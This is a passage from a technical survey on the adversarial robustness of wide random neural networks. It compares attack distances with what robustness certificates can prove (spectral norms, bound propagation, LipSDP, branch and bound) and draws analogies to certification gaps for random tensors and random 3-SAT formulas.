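The experiments used standard attack software on four kinds of random network, with 200 networks and ten random images for each input size $n$. As $n$ grew, the median $\ell_1$ distance increased like $\sqrt n$, the Euclidean distance stayed constant, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance fell like $1/\sqrt n$, all matching the theory. Attacks only give upper bounds on the true distance, but these scale the same way as the proven lower bound.

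On MNIST, again with odd and even digits, training left the median $\ell_1$ distance of real images about the same and reduced that of random images. On CIFAR10, where the networks separated two groups of five classes, training reduced the median distance of both real and random images by a factor of roughly three. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR10 networks may rely on noise-like signals. Those networks classified 98.8% of training images correctly but only 82.5% of test images, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it.

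One idealised form of training draws a random network from among those that fit the data. If another random network of the same kind supplied the labels, then on average over those labels the trained network has the same distribution as an untrained one. The robustness guarantee therefore still holds after training. The trained network is also still fragile, because every theorem about typical random networks applies to it, including those about gradient attacks. Real labels need not resemble the output of a random network, so this result is only weak evidence about ordinary training.

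### Random noise in deep networks

The robustness-guarantees paper also proves that, for fully connected networks, moving from $x$ along a single direction chosen independently of the weights preserves the output's sign with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a distance of about $0.61\,\delta\,\|x\|$. With $\|x\| = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a move of length 6 preserves the sign in at least 90% of weight draws. By contrast, a 90% guarantee against every direction at once could not extend beyond a distance of 0.13 for a random linear classifier.

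Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, proves a bound on random noise that applies to any given ReLU network, trained or random. If the network has $N$ neurons and $d$ inputs, noise of length $r$ in a uniformly random direction changes the answer with probability at most

$$N e^{-a(x)^2 d/(2r^2)}.$$

The ReLUs divide the input space into convex regions on which the answer is constant, and each region has at most $N$ flat faces. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly parallel to any given face, so even noise much longer than $a(x)$ rarely crosses it. Adding up the crossing probabilities for all the faces gives the bound. Kůrková concludes that random testing is unlikely to find adversarial examples.

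Kůrková's bound is weak because it depends on $a(x)$, the distance to the nearest face of the region, where some neuron switches on or off. In a wide network, that distance is usually much shorter than the distance to a point where the network's answer changes. Take a random network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\|x\| = 100$. The nearest face is typically about 0.0001 away, and the bound becomes vacuous once the noise is longer than about 0.003, although the network tolerates noise about as long as the input. However, the bound holds for a specific network without any assumption about its weights, and $a(x)$ is easy to compute.

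### Simple functions can be fragile

The hope for short robustness proofs depends on simple functions being robust at a useful radius. Parity, which is 1 if the number of ones in the string is odd and 0 otherwise, is a counterexample. A one-line program computes it and its truth table compresses well, yet flipping any single bit changes the answer. De Palma and colleagues use parity to show that a function with a short description can still be unlikely, since a random network computes it with a probability exponentially small in $n$.

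The function that returns the first bit of the string is just as simple, and one well-chosen flip also changes its answer. But finding that flip by trying bits at random takes about $n/2$ attempts on average. Two of the sensitivity measures in the experiments of Valle Pérez and colleagues give opposite results for this function. One is the share of strings that have at least one differently classified neighbour, which is 100%. The other includes the average share of neighbours with a different answer, which is $1/n$.

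The comparison below uses strings of 10,000 bits for every example. The network has two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons and 32-bit weights.

| Function | Description | Chosen flips | Random flips (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | one line of code | 1 | 1 |
| First bit | one line of code | 1 | about 5,000 |
| Random ReLU network | at most about 6 billion bits | about 13 | about 3,300 |
| Uniformly random function | about $2^{10{,}000}$ bits | 1 | 2 |

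The two functions with the shortest descriptions are as fragile to chosen flips as the uniformly random one.

### What "low complexity" can mean

De Palma and colleagues also claim that all functions as insensitive as theirs have low Kolmogorov complexity. "Low" here can only mean low compared with the $2^n$ bits of a full truth table. One can choose more than $2^{n/6}$ strings that all differ from each other in at least a quarter of their bits. Suppose a coin toss for each chosen string decides whether the function is 1 on all strings within $n/10$ flips of it, and the function is 0 everywhere else. Nearly all strings are then far from any string on which the function takes a different value, but a typical such function takes about $2^{n/6}$ bits to describe, which is a 502-digit number for $n = 10{,}000$.

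A random network can be described by listing its weights, which takes six billion bits, a tiny fraction of $2^{10{,}000}$. But every network of that size has a description this short, whether it is trained or random, robust or fragile. Low complexity in this relative sense is therefore no reason to expect robustness.

A stricter reading requires a program that is short in absolute terms. Most random networks probably fail this test. Even a random linear classifier has $n$ weights with independent random signs, and its truth table almost always determines those signs. Encoding $n$ random signs almost always takes a program of nearly $n$ bits or more. A defender of the hope could therefore reply that random networks are fragile because they are not really simple.

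### Networks that grow from a short seed

Cryptography suggests an answer to this reply. A secure pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a random seed of, say, 256 bits into a very long string. No polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes they do.

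We can draw the weights, rounded to a fixed precision, using the generator's output instead of random bits. The network then has a short description, consisting of the seed, the generator and the list of layer widths. This description should fit in a few kilobytes, even if the network has hundreds of millions of weights.

Almost all of these networks are as fragile as truly random ones. For a fixed input, a polynomial-time test can check whether the one-step gradient attack flips the sign of the output. Suppose the attack succeeds for 95% of truly random weights. If it succeeded for a noticeably smaller share of seeds, the test would distinguish the generator's output from random bits, and the generator would not be secure. So the attack must succeed for about 95% of seeds too. The same reasoning applies to the greedy search for bit flips, and to random inputs if one can sample them efficiently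 without using the seed.

Under the cryptographic assumption, a short description does not make even a typical network in this family robust. The seeded networks have the same architecture and observable behaviour as ordinary random networks, so they are harder to dismiss as a special case than parity, which random networks almost never compute.

The argument does not cover every measure of simplicity. A compression algorithm run on the truth table cannot find the seed, so by that measure a seeded network is no simpler than a random one. Valle Pérez and colleagues similarly exclude pseudorandom outputs from their general bound because practical measures would wrongly rate them as complex. There is also no reason to think that training favours weights from a cryptographic generator. A defender of the hope could still argue that trained networks are simple in some more useful sense, but would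 have to specify that sense.

By the same argument, if a polynomial-time algorithm could certify some radius for most truly random networks, it would also have to succeed for most seeds, because the algorithm would serve as the test. But we cannot transfer the lower bound in Theorem 1 to seeded networks this way, because we would need an efficient test that no nearby string has a different answer, and no such test is known at the distances in the theorem.

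## What can be certified about a wide random network

In a wide random network of moderate depth, a gradient step of about $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length usually flips the sign of the output, and the function is nearly linear over that distance. The remaining question is how much of that distance can be covered by a certificate that takes little compute.

We use one example throughout the comparison, a network with $d = 1{,}000$ input coordinates and one hidden layer of $N = 100{,}000$ neurons. The hidden weights have variance $2/N$, so the hidden layer preserves the length of its input on average, and the output weights have variance 1. Rescaling the weights would not change any of the radii below. The input and the gradient both have norm $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. The output is typically about as large, and we take it to be exactly 31.6. Linear extrapolation then reaches zero at a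 distance of 1, which we call the attack distance.

### The true Lipschitz constant

An upper bound $L$ on the Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of $|h(x)|/L$, so a smaller bound certifies a larger radius. In the example, the gradient at $x$ shows that $L$ must be at least 31.6. If the true Lipschitz constant were much larger, no method based on it could certify a radius close to the attack distance.

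Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) proved in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* that a random ReLU network with one hidden layer of any width has a Lipschitz constant of at most $C\sqrt d$ with high probability, where $C$ is a universal constant. They also proved a lower bound of $\sqrt d/(4\sqrt 2)$.

Counting activation patterns nearly gives the upper bound. The gradient is the sum of $a_i w_i$ over the neurons that are on, where $w_i$ holds the weights into neuron $i$ and $a_i$ is its output weight. Each neuron turns on or off at a hyperplane through the origin, and $N$ such hyperplanes cut $d$-dimensional space into at most about $(eN/d)^d$ regions. In the example, this is $10^{2434}$, a tiny fraction of the $2^{100{,}000} \approx 10^{30{,}103}$ conceivable on/off patterns.

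With the hidden weights fixed and the output weights drawn at random, the gradient's norm for any one pattern is close to 31.6, and the probability of a much larger value falls off like a Gaussian tail. Adding up these probabilities over $10^{2434}$ patterns shows that there is unlikely to be one with a gradient longer than about 200. The resulting bound is of order $\sqrt{d\ln(N/d)}$, which still grows slowly with the width.

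Geuchen and colleagues remove the logarithm by covering the patterns instead of counting them. Neighbouring regions differ in only a few neurons and have almost the same gradient, so treating them separately makes the bound looser than necessary. For any given accuracy, a set of representative patterns is enough, and its size depends on $d$ but not on $N$. Applying Dudley's theorem to these coverings gives a bound of $C\sqrt d$.

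For deeper networks, the same authors had an upper bound with a factor of $(3\sqrt2)^L$, where $L$ from here on is the number of hidden layers. The October 2026 version of the paper by Dirksen and colleagues replaces this exponential factor by a very small one. For sufficiently wide networks without biases, they prove that the Lipschitz constant is of order

$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)},$$

with upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor. The factor $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ is 1 for one hidden layer and still only 2.4 for a hundred.

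Their upper bound combines a covering argument with the layer-by-layer split of the gradient that Bartlett and colleagues used. For a fixed accuracy, the covering needs only a net on the unit sphere whose number of points has a logarithm of about $d\ln L$.

A better proof could not remove the logarithm of the depth. The slope of a network of depth $L$ changes noticeably over a distance of about $1/L$, so the unit sphere contains roughly $L^d$ inputs with noticeably different slopes, and the largest of $L^d$ independent Gaussians is of order $\sqrt{d\ln L}$. Dirksen and colleagues make this argument rigorous by comparing the network's outputs at pairs of nearby points.

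Typical wide networks are therefore robust out to a constant fraction of the attack distance, or a fraction that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ with depth. De Palma and colleagues' lower bound had the same scaling in $d$ for a fixed input and infinite width, whereas these results cover finite widths and all inputs at once. However, the upper bound requires a large width, $N \ge C d L^4\ln^2(eL)$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and three hidden layers, this is about 357,000 neurons per layer even if $C = 1$.

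### The product of spectral norms

The simplest certificate multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices. For a Gaussian matrix with $N$ rows and $d$ columns, the norm is close to the standard deviation of the entries times $\sqrt N + \sqrt d$. In the example the hidden matrix has norm

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}}\,\big(\sqrt N + \sqrt d\big) \approx 1.56,$$

and the row of output weights has norm $\sqrt N \approx 316$. Their product is about 492, so the certified radius is $31.6/492 \approx 0.064$. This is about one sixteenth of the attack distance.

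Adding two hidden layers of the same width reduces the certified radius to 0.008, because each new matrix is square and has norm $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.8$, which raises the product of the norms to about 3,900. The gradient norm at $x$ stays near 31.6, so the attack distance is still about 1.

The certified radius also shrinks as the network gets wider. With one hidden layer, it is about $\sqrt{d/(2N)}$ when $N$ is much larger than $d$, so a hundred times as many neurons make it ten times smaller, although the true Lipschitz constant does not depend on the width. For the narrowing networks of Daniely and Schacham, the same certificate came within a small factor of the adversarial distance because no layer was wider than the input.

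The loss arises because the product of norms allows neurons to switch in combinations that no input produces. A network that Geuchen and colleagues use for a related purpose shows this on a small scale. It has two inputs, three hidden neurons and the function

$$h(x,y) = -\sigma(x-y) + \sigma(y-x) + \sigma(2x-y).$$

The first two neurons are opposites, so exactly one of them is on unless $x = y$. The gradient is therefore $(1,0)$ or $(-1,1)$ almost everywhere, and the Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. If all three neurons could switch independently, the first two could be on together while the third is off, and the slope would be $\sqrt8 \approx 2.83$. The product of norms gives an upper bound of 5.1.

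In the wide example, too, turning on exactly the neurons that raise the output along any chosen input direction gives a slope of $\sqrt{2N}/\pi \approx 142$, more than four times the gradient at $x$. So no certificate that lets all neurons switch independently can have a radius above $31.6/142 \approx 0.22$. The product of norms gives an even smaller radius because it also assumes that the input changes in the direction the first matrix stretches most, and that the resulting change in the hidden layer aligns perfectly with the output weights.

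### Tracking which neurons can switch

Most neurons cannot switch if the ball is small. In the example, a neuron's input at $x$ is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.14, and moving $x$ by $r$ can change it by at most about $0.14r$. The neuron is unstable if this change can bring its input to zero, so it is unstable with probability $P(|g| < r)$, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian. About 5% of the neurons (5,100) are unstable at the radius of 0.064 that the product of norms certifies, and 68% (68,000) are unstable at the attack distance of 1.

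These unstable neurons do not all switch together. A move of length 1 in a direction unrelated to the weights switches only about 1% of the neurons, and the other unstable neurons switch only for moves in other directions. A certificate has to cover every direction, and it is difficult to do this without treating all the unstable neurons as if they could switch at once.

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, passes these bounds through the ReLU, and uses the results to bound the next layer. It lets each neuron take any value in its interval regardless of the others. In the example, it therefore adds up the possible changes of about 50,000 active neurons as if they all had the worst sign, and the certified radius is only 0.006, a tenth of what even the product of norms gives.

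Linear bounds keep more information. As Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, explain, one can enclose the graph of an unstable ReLU in a triangle. If the neuron's input $v$ lies between $s < 0$ and $t > 0$, its output $z$ satisfies

$$z \ge 0,\qquad z \ge v,\qquad z \le \frac{t}{t-s}\,(v - s).$$

A stable ReLU is linear on the ball, so only unstable ReLUs need to be approximated with linear constraints. Linear programming finds the worst output that these constraints allow. Linear bound propagation is a faster version that uses only one lower and one upper line per neuron. It carries these bounds through the network as linear functions of the input, so terms from different neurons can still cancel.

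In the example, both methods certify a radius of about 0.15. Near this radius, the linear part of the bound contributes about $31.6r$ and the triangles add an error of about $1{,}130r^2$. The error is quadratic because a larger ball makes more neurons unstable and enlarges each triangle. The bound allows every unstable neuron with an unfavourable output weight to take the value at the top of its triangle, and with thousands of such neurons the total error soon exceeds the output.

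Applying the product of norms to the unstable neurons alone gives a better bound in this example. Each unstable neuron has a slope of 0 or 1, which differs from one half by one half. Setting these slopes to one half makes the network a fixed linear function with a slope of about 30. The remainder has a slope of at most half the product of the spectral norm of the unstable neurons' weight matrix and the norm of their output weights. At radius 0.32, a quarter of the neurons are unstable and the total slope is at most 97, so the sign cannot change. Fewer neurons are unstable closer to $x$, so the slope bound is smaller there, and integrating it outward from $x$ raises the certified radius to about 0.42. The calculation requires little more than computing spectral norms.

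The same norms also give a short proof that the gradient changes by less than its own length within a radius of about 0.06. A typical move of length 1 changes the gradient by only 14%, so the network is much closer to linear than this bound guarantees.

| Certificate in the one-hidden-layer example | Radius | Scaling with width $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.006 | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.064 | $N^{-1/2}$ |
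| Linear bounds | 0.15 | $N^{-1/4}$ |
| LipSDP, over all inputs | 0.14 to 0.18 | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| Norms of the unstable neurons only | 0.42 | $N^{-1/4}$ |
| Attack distance | 1 | constant |

All the certified radii tend to zero as the width grows and $d$ stays fixed. The scalings hold for widths much larger than $d$. LipSDP is a semidefinite method explained below. Adding layers makes the certificates looser, because the bounds on a later neuron's input depend on the approximations made in earlier layers.

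### Semidefinite bounds

Semidefinite programming optimises over matrices that have no negative eigenvalues. Unlike the triangles, it can relate neurons to each other. Raghunathan and colleagues start from the fact that $z = \max(v, 0)$ is equivalent to the three conditions $z \ge 0$, $z \ge v$ and $z(z - v) = 0$. They introduce a matrix whose entries represent all products of pairs of inputs and neurons, so the conditions are linear in these entries. Requiring the matrix to have rank one would make the entries products of actual numbers, and the problem would be exact but hard to solve. Dropping this requirement makes the problem solvable in polynomial time and still gives a valid bound.

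A two-neuron example from their paper shows the benefit of the semidefinite bound. Let $z_1 = \sigma(x_1 + x_2)$ and $z_2 = \sigma(x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The largest possible value of $z_1 + z_2$ is $2\epsilon$. Interval bounds give $4\epsilon$, because each neuron alone can reach $2\epsilon$. Linear programming gives $3\epsilon$, and the semidefinite bound is at most $2.83\epsilon$.

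For random weights they prove that the gap grows with the dimension. They consider $m$ hidden neurons with random weights of $-1$ or $1$, output weights all equal to 1, and inputs between $-1$ and 1. The linear programming bound on the output is at least $md/2$. The semidefinite bound is at most a constant times

$$m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$$

with high probability. When $m \ge d$, the semidefinite bound is smaller by a factor of order $\sqrt d$.

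This result is less informative about random classifiers than it seems. The proof bounds the semidefinite value by $\sqrt d$ times the product of the spectral norms, so the product of norms would also beat linear programming by the same factor. When the output weights all equal 1, the neurons' contributions do not cancel, so the true maximum in a wide network is also of order $m\sqrt d$ and the semidefinite bound is the right size. With random signs, the true maximum drops to order $d\sqrt m$, but the guarantee stays the same. For $m = 100{,}000$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the guarantee is then too large by a factor of about ten.

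LipSDP, which *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced, bounds the Lipschitz constant instead of the output. Take two inputs and let $\delta v_i$ and $\delta z_i$ be the differences in a neuron's input and output. A ReLU has slope between 0 and 1, so

$$\delta z_i\,(\delta v_i - \delta z_i) \ge 0.$$

LipSDP gives each of these inequalities a non-negative weight and checks whether their weighted sum implies a bound on the change in the network's output. This check is a single matrix inequality, and semidefinite programming finds the weights that give the best bound. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation* offers a variant that takes less computation, with one weight per layer instead of one per neuron. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative method with a polynomial-time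 guarantee, but one that scales much worse than the product of norms.

With one hidden layer, we can work out roughly what LipSDP achieves on the example without running it. A theorem in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives an explicit bound of this type. For a ReLU network with one output, it is

$$\tfrac12\,\|a^\top W\| + \tfrac12\,\|W^\top T W\|^{1/2},$$

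where $W$ is the hidden weight matrix and $a$ the vector of output weights. $T$ can be any diagonal matrix for which $T - aa^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues. The first term treats every neuron as half on, as above. Choosing $T_{ii} = |a_i|\sum_j |a_j|$ gives a bound of about 220, less than half the product of norms.

LipSDP cannot do much better here. Its inequalities allow a relaxed solution in which every neuron's error has the same sign as its output weight, so nothing cancels. This solution has a slope of about $\sqrt{N/\pi} \approx 178$, and LipSDP's bound is at least this large. The certified radius is therefore between 0.14 and 0.18. Like the product of norms, LipSDP's bound grows with the square root of the width, although the true Lipschitz constant does not grow.

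Restricting LipSDP to a ball, where most neurons have a fixed slope, should help in the same way it helped the product of norms. But the example is far too large for a standard solver, since its matrix inequality has about 101,000 rows. On networks with at most 500 hidden neurons, Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per input for their semidefinite program and 5 minutes for their linear program.

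*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives a similar ranking in general. It finds that semidefinite relaxations are usually loose. It describes linear programming as the next tightest approach, and says bound propagation and Lipschitz methods tend to be much faster.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines these relaxations with the splitting used in exhaustive search. It picks one unstable neuron at a time, splits the ball into the part where the neuron is on and the part where it is off, and recomputes the bound on each. The neuron is linear on each part, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The method splits again only where the bound is still too weak, so with a good relaxation it stops much earlier than exhaustive search.

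The wide example is a bad case for branch and bound because the error is spread over so many neurons. At radius 0.5, about 38,000 neurons are unstable and the triangles contribute a total error of about 270. The slope uses up half of the output of 31.6, so the error would have to fall below about 16. If each split removes only the error of its own neuron, a branch has to fix on the order of 12,000 neurons, even if the verifier always splits the neuron with the largest error.

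This estimate ignores that each split also cuts away part of the ball, which makes many later combinations impossible, so a verifier can discard them. But the number of patterns that do occur can still be exponential in $d$, and no small set of neurons that would settle most of the cases is apparent from the weights. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, early exact methods could take hours or longer for a single input even on a network with only about 100 hidden neurons, although later exact methods handled moderately large networks.

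### Measurements on random networks

Experiments on random networks also find gaps between certificates and attacks. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* tests a small convolutional network with random weights. Averaged over ten images, fast linear bound propagation certified a perturbation size of 0.0058. Solving the full linear programs for every neuron, which takes far more computation, raised this only to 0.0063. The attack succeeded at 0.0149, so the certificates covered around 40% of the attack's distance. The true adversarial distance could lie anywhere between the certified size and the attack's, but the wide example suggests that most of the gap comes from the certificates.

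Recent work on Lipschitz constants has mainly improved speed. *ECLipsE* (2024), by Xu and Sivaranjani, replaces the large matrix inequality of LipSDP with a sequence of small ones, one per layer. On a random network with 100 layers of 60 neurons, it took about 110 seconds and gave a bound of 4.4, compared with 8.9 for the product of norms. With two layers, the bounds were 1.2 and 1.4 respectively. A version that avoids semidefinite programming gave 6.3 for the 100-layer network and runs in a fraction of a second on networks of similar size.

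If the weights are Gaussian, a factor-of-two improvement over 100 layers is small, because the product of norms loses a factor of about 2.8 at every layer. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE is nearly as tight as LipSDP, so most of the remaining looseness probably comes from LipSDP's inequalities rather than ECLipsE's shortcuts. The same paper describes EP-LipSDP, which turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem without weakening its bound. This makes the method more scalable but cannot tighten the bound.

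Considering only a ball around the input makes a much bigger difference. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) track the range of each neuron's input over the ball, use it to narrow the range of slopes, and pass this information to the next layer. They compared 13 algorithms on random ReLU networks with five inputs, 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 neurons per layer, with a ten-minute limit. Their most accurate local method and two versions of LipSDP gave the tightest bounds. Two other methods ran out of time on some of these networks, including one with only five layers.

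On networks with 30 to 70 layers and a smooth activation function, ordinary LipSDP exceeded a one-hour limit. Splitting the network into blocks of ten layers and multiplying the blocks' bounds made LipSDP feasible, but the local method sometimes gave a bound more than $10^9$ times smaller. The comparison favours the local method because its bound only has to hold on a ball of radius 1, whereas LipSDP's has to hold for all inputs. It is still the right comparison for robustness near one input.

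The most informative test used a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons and leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs. The product of norms was $3.07\times10^{10}$, about $2\times10^{13}$ times the gradient norm of 0.0015 at the chosen input. This is a factor of 2.8 per layer, close to the loss expected for square Gaussian matrices. As the ball shrank, the local bound fell by many orders of magnitude and approached the gradient norm. For the most accurate variant, the bound dropped sharply at a radius of $1/25$.

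The certificate is therefore almost tight in a small enough ball, where nearly every neuron is stable. But a radius of $1/25$ is only 1.6% of that input's norm, while the linear benchmark $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ for five inputs is 45%, so the test does not show that the bound remains tight at distances where an attack could succeed. These networks are also narrow and have very few inputs, which makes them very different from the wide networks in the theorems.

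### From most networks to the one in hand

In the wide example, we can be confident of much more than we can prove. The conclusion of Geuchen and colleagues' theorem fails for at most a fraction of about $2e^{-d}$ of weight draws, unless an unspecified constant in the theorem is very small. For $d = 1{,}000$, this is roughly $10^{-434}$. Anyone who drew the weights themselves could trust the conclusion more than they could trust a computer to check a certificate correctly.

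The theorem is still not a certificate. It assumes that the weights were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and a given list of weights does not prove that they were. Someone could have chosen the weights deliberately to pass simple statistical tests but give a steep slope near one input. The theorem also leaves the constant $C$ unspecified, so it does not give a numerical radius.

A proof for the actual weights has to show that no input in the ball activates a set of neurons whose contributions reinforce each other. Checking this directly would require testing every point of an exponentially large net, as with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues.

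## Whether true statements about random objects have short proofs

Nobody has settled whether better methods could close the gap between the robustness we can certify for a wide random network and its actual robustness. Researchers have studied similar gaps in simpler random problems, where they know much more about both what is true and what certificates can prove.

### A quadratic form over ±1 vectors

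Let $W$ be a symmetric $n \times n$ matrix whose entries above the diagonal are independent Gaussians with variance $1/n$. The problem is to find the maximum of $x^\top W x$ over the $2^n$ vectors $x$ with each coordinate equal to $\pm 1/\sqrt n$. For large $n$ this maximum is about 1.53, according to a formula from statistical physics.

All these vectors have length 1, so the largest eigenvalue of $W$ is an upper bound. It is about 2 and takes little time to compute. The bound is too large because it covers every unit vector, and the eigenvector that reaches 2 does not have coordinates of equal size.

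*Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein, 2019) distinguishes optimisation from certification. Optimisation means finding a vector with a large value. Rounding the top eigenvector to $\pm 1/\sqrt n$ gives about 1.27, and a more recent algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the true maximum, assuming a widely believed conjecture. Certification means computing an upper bound that is valid for every matrix. The paper gives evidence that, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm certifies a bound of $2 - \varepsilon$ for most random matrices. So there is apparently no fast way to prove that a vector is nearly optimal, even though a fast algorithm can find such a vector.

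Their argument uses matrices with a hidden solution. They take a random matrix and rotate the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues until a randomly chosen ±1 vector lies in their span. The eigenvalues stay the same, but the maximum over ±1 vectors is now close to 2. A valid certifier cannot output $2 - \varepsilon$ for such a matrix if the hidden vector's value is higher than that. So a valid certifier that outputs $2 - \varepsilon$ for most ordinary random matrices could distinguish the two kinds of matrix.

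The evidence that no fast algorithm can tell them apart is indirect. Bandeira and colleagues reduce the question to a standard detection problem and show that no low-degree polynomial in the data solves it. Researchers believe this test correctly predicts the limits of polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of problems, but it is not a proof. If the prediction is right, it covers every convex relaxation solvable in polynomial time, including semidefinite programs, because each produces a valid upper bound.

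### A cubic form on the sphere

In the quadratic problem the certificate is too large by a constant factor of about 1.3. For cubic forms the factor grows with the dimension. Let

$$h(x) = \sum_{i,j,k} a_{ijk}\,x_i x_j x_k,$$

where the $n^3$ coefficients are independent standard Gaussians and $x$ is any unit vector. At a fixed $x$ the value is a standard Gaussian, and the maximum over the sphere is of order $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors.

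A simple certificate arranges the coefficients in a matrix with $n$ rows and $n^2$ columns and computes its spectral norm, which is about $n$. This treats the $n^2$ products $x_j x_k$ as if they could vary independently. A sum-of-squares certificate keeps track of more of the relations between them. It is an identity

$$c - h(x) = s_1(x)^2 + \dots + s_m(x)^2$$

that holds for all unit vectors $x$, where the $s_i$ are polynomials. Squares are never negative, so $h(x) \le c$ everywhere on the sphere.

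Hopkins, Shi and Steurer (2015), in *Tensor principal component analysis via sum-of-squares proofs*, show that degree-4 certificates of this kind reach $c \approx n^{3/4}$, up to logarithms, and that no significantly better degree-4 certificate exists. For $n = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the true maximum is about 100, the sum-of-squares bound is 1,000 and the simple matrix bound is 10,000. To prove the second claim, they construct a list of fake averages for all polynomials of degree up to four. These averages satisfy every rule that a degree-4 proof can use, but they give $h$ an average of about $n^{3/4}$, which is larger than any real distribution on the sphere could give.

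Higher degrees help slowly. Bhattiprolu, Guruswami and Lee (2016), in *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Maxima of Random Tensors on the Sphere*, consider random forms of degree $k$ and certificates of degree $q$. They prove that the certified bound exceeds the true maximum by at most a factor of about

$$\left(\frac nq\right)^{k/4 - 1/2}.$$

For a cubic form, halving this factor requires making $q$ 16 times as large, and the semidefinite program has size $n^{O(q)}$. A later lower bound that they cite has the same form, with a power of $q$ in place of $q$. Closing the gap this way would therefore require $q$ to grow as a power of $n$, which would make the certificates far larger than polynomial in $n$.

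### How far the analogy with networks goes

Certificates for networks also lose accuracy by covering cases that cannot occur. The product of spectral norms covers combinations of active neurons that no input produces, just as the eigenvalue bound covers vectors that the problem excludes.

For one hidden layer, expanding the ReLU into polynomials makes the resemblance more specific. Since $\sigma(z) = z/2 + |z|/2$ and $|z|$ is symmetric, the expansion has a linear term and terms of even degree. On a sphere of inputs, a sufficiently wide random network is therefore close to the sum of a constant, a random linear form, a random quadratic form, a random form of degree four and so on. The length of the coefficient vector gives the exact maximum of the linear form, and the largest eigenvalue gives that of the quadratic form. From degree four onwards, the known certificates overestimate the maximum.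 At degree four, the formula of Bhattiprolu and colleagues gives an overestimate by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, which is about 32 for $d = 1{,}000$.

This does not prove that robustness certificates have a similar gap. A certificate for one input only has to cover a small ball, where the network is nearly linear, and it need not bound each degree separately. At moderate widths the coefficients of the higher-degree forms are also far from independent, because they all come from the same neurons. A verifier with access to the individual neurons might be able to exploit this dependence.

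Repeating the argument of Bandeira and colleagues would require networks that no fast test can distinguish from random ones but that have an adversarial example much closer than usual. The results on quadratic and cubic forms do not provide such networks at the relevant distances.

### Proofs that exist but are hard to find

The hope for short robustness proofs assumes both that such proofs exist and that an algorithm can find them in polynomial time. The evidence for the quadratic form concerns only the second assumption. Even if no fast algorithm can detect a hidden ±1 vector, a typical random matrix might still have a short proof that it contains none. The distinction matters less for sum-of-squares proofs, because semidefinite programming finds them in time roughly polynomial in their size. The lower bound for cubic forms rules out short sum-of-squares proofs, but not short proofs in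 other systems.

Random 3-SAT formulas more clearly separate the question of whether a short proof exists from the question of how to find one. A random formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses almost always has no satisfying assignment once $m$ exceeds about $4.27n$. The statement "no assignment works" resembles a robustness claim because it covers exponentially many cases.

*Easily refutable subformulas of large random 3CNF formulas* (Feige and Ofek, 2007) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that proves unsatisfiability for most 3CNF formulas with $n$ variables and at least $cn^{3/2}$ clauses, where $c$ is a large constant. *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF formulas* (Feige, Kim and Ofek, 2006) shows that short proofs still exist for most formulas down to about $n^{7/5}$ clauses. Anyone can check these proofs in polynomial time, but the paper's method for finding them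 takes time $2^{O(n^{0.2}\log n)}$.

The proof has three parts:

1. The imbalance $I$ adds up, over all variables, the difference between the number of positive and negated appearances. It limits how many of the $3m$ entries in the clauses an assignment can make true.
2. The largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of a matrix built from the formula limits how many clauses can have exactly one or two true entries. Together with the imbalance, it implies that a satisfying assignment must make an odd number of entries true in all but $(I + \lambda n)/2$ of the clauses.
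3. A list of $t$ small groups of clauses contradicts this. In each group, every variable appears an even number of times and the total number of negations is odd. If every clause in the group had an odd number of true entries, adding up the corresponding equations modulo 2 would give $0 = 1$. So each group contains at least one clause with an even number of true entries.

If no clause belongs to more than $s$ groups, at least $t/s$ clauses have an even number of true entries. A satisfying assignment allows at most $(I + \lambda n)/2$ such clauses, so the formula is unsatisfiable if $t/s$ is larger. At $m \approx n^{1.4}$, both quantities are of order $n^{1.2}$, so the proof works if the constant in front of $n^{1.4}$ is large enough. The imbalance and the eigenvalue are quick to compute. The list of groups is hard to find but easy to check.

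*Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random 3CNF Formulas* (2011) turns these witnesses into short proofs in a standard system of propositional logic. *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (2013) uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics to argue that such witnesses also exist for much sparser formulas.

| Number of clauses | Proofs of unsatisfiability for most formulas |
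|---|---|
| above about $n^{1.5}$ | a polynomial-time algorithm finds them |
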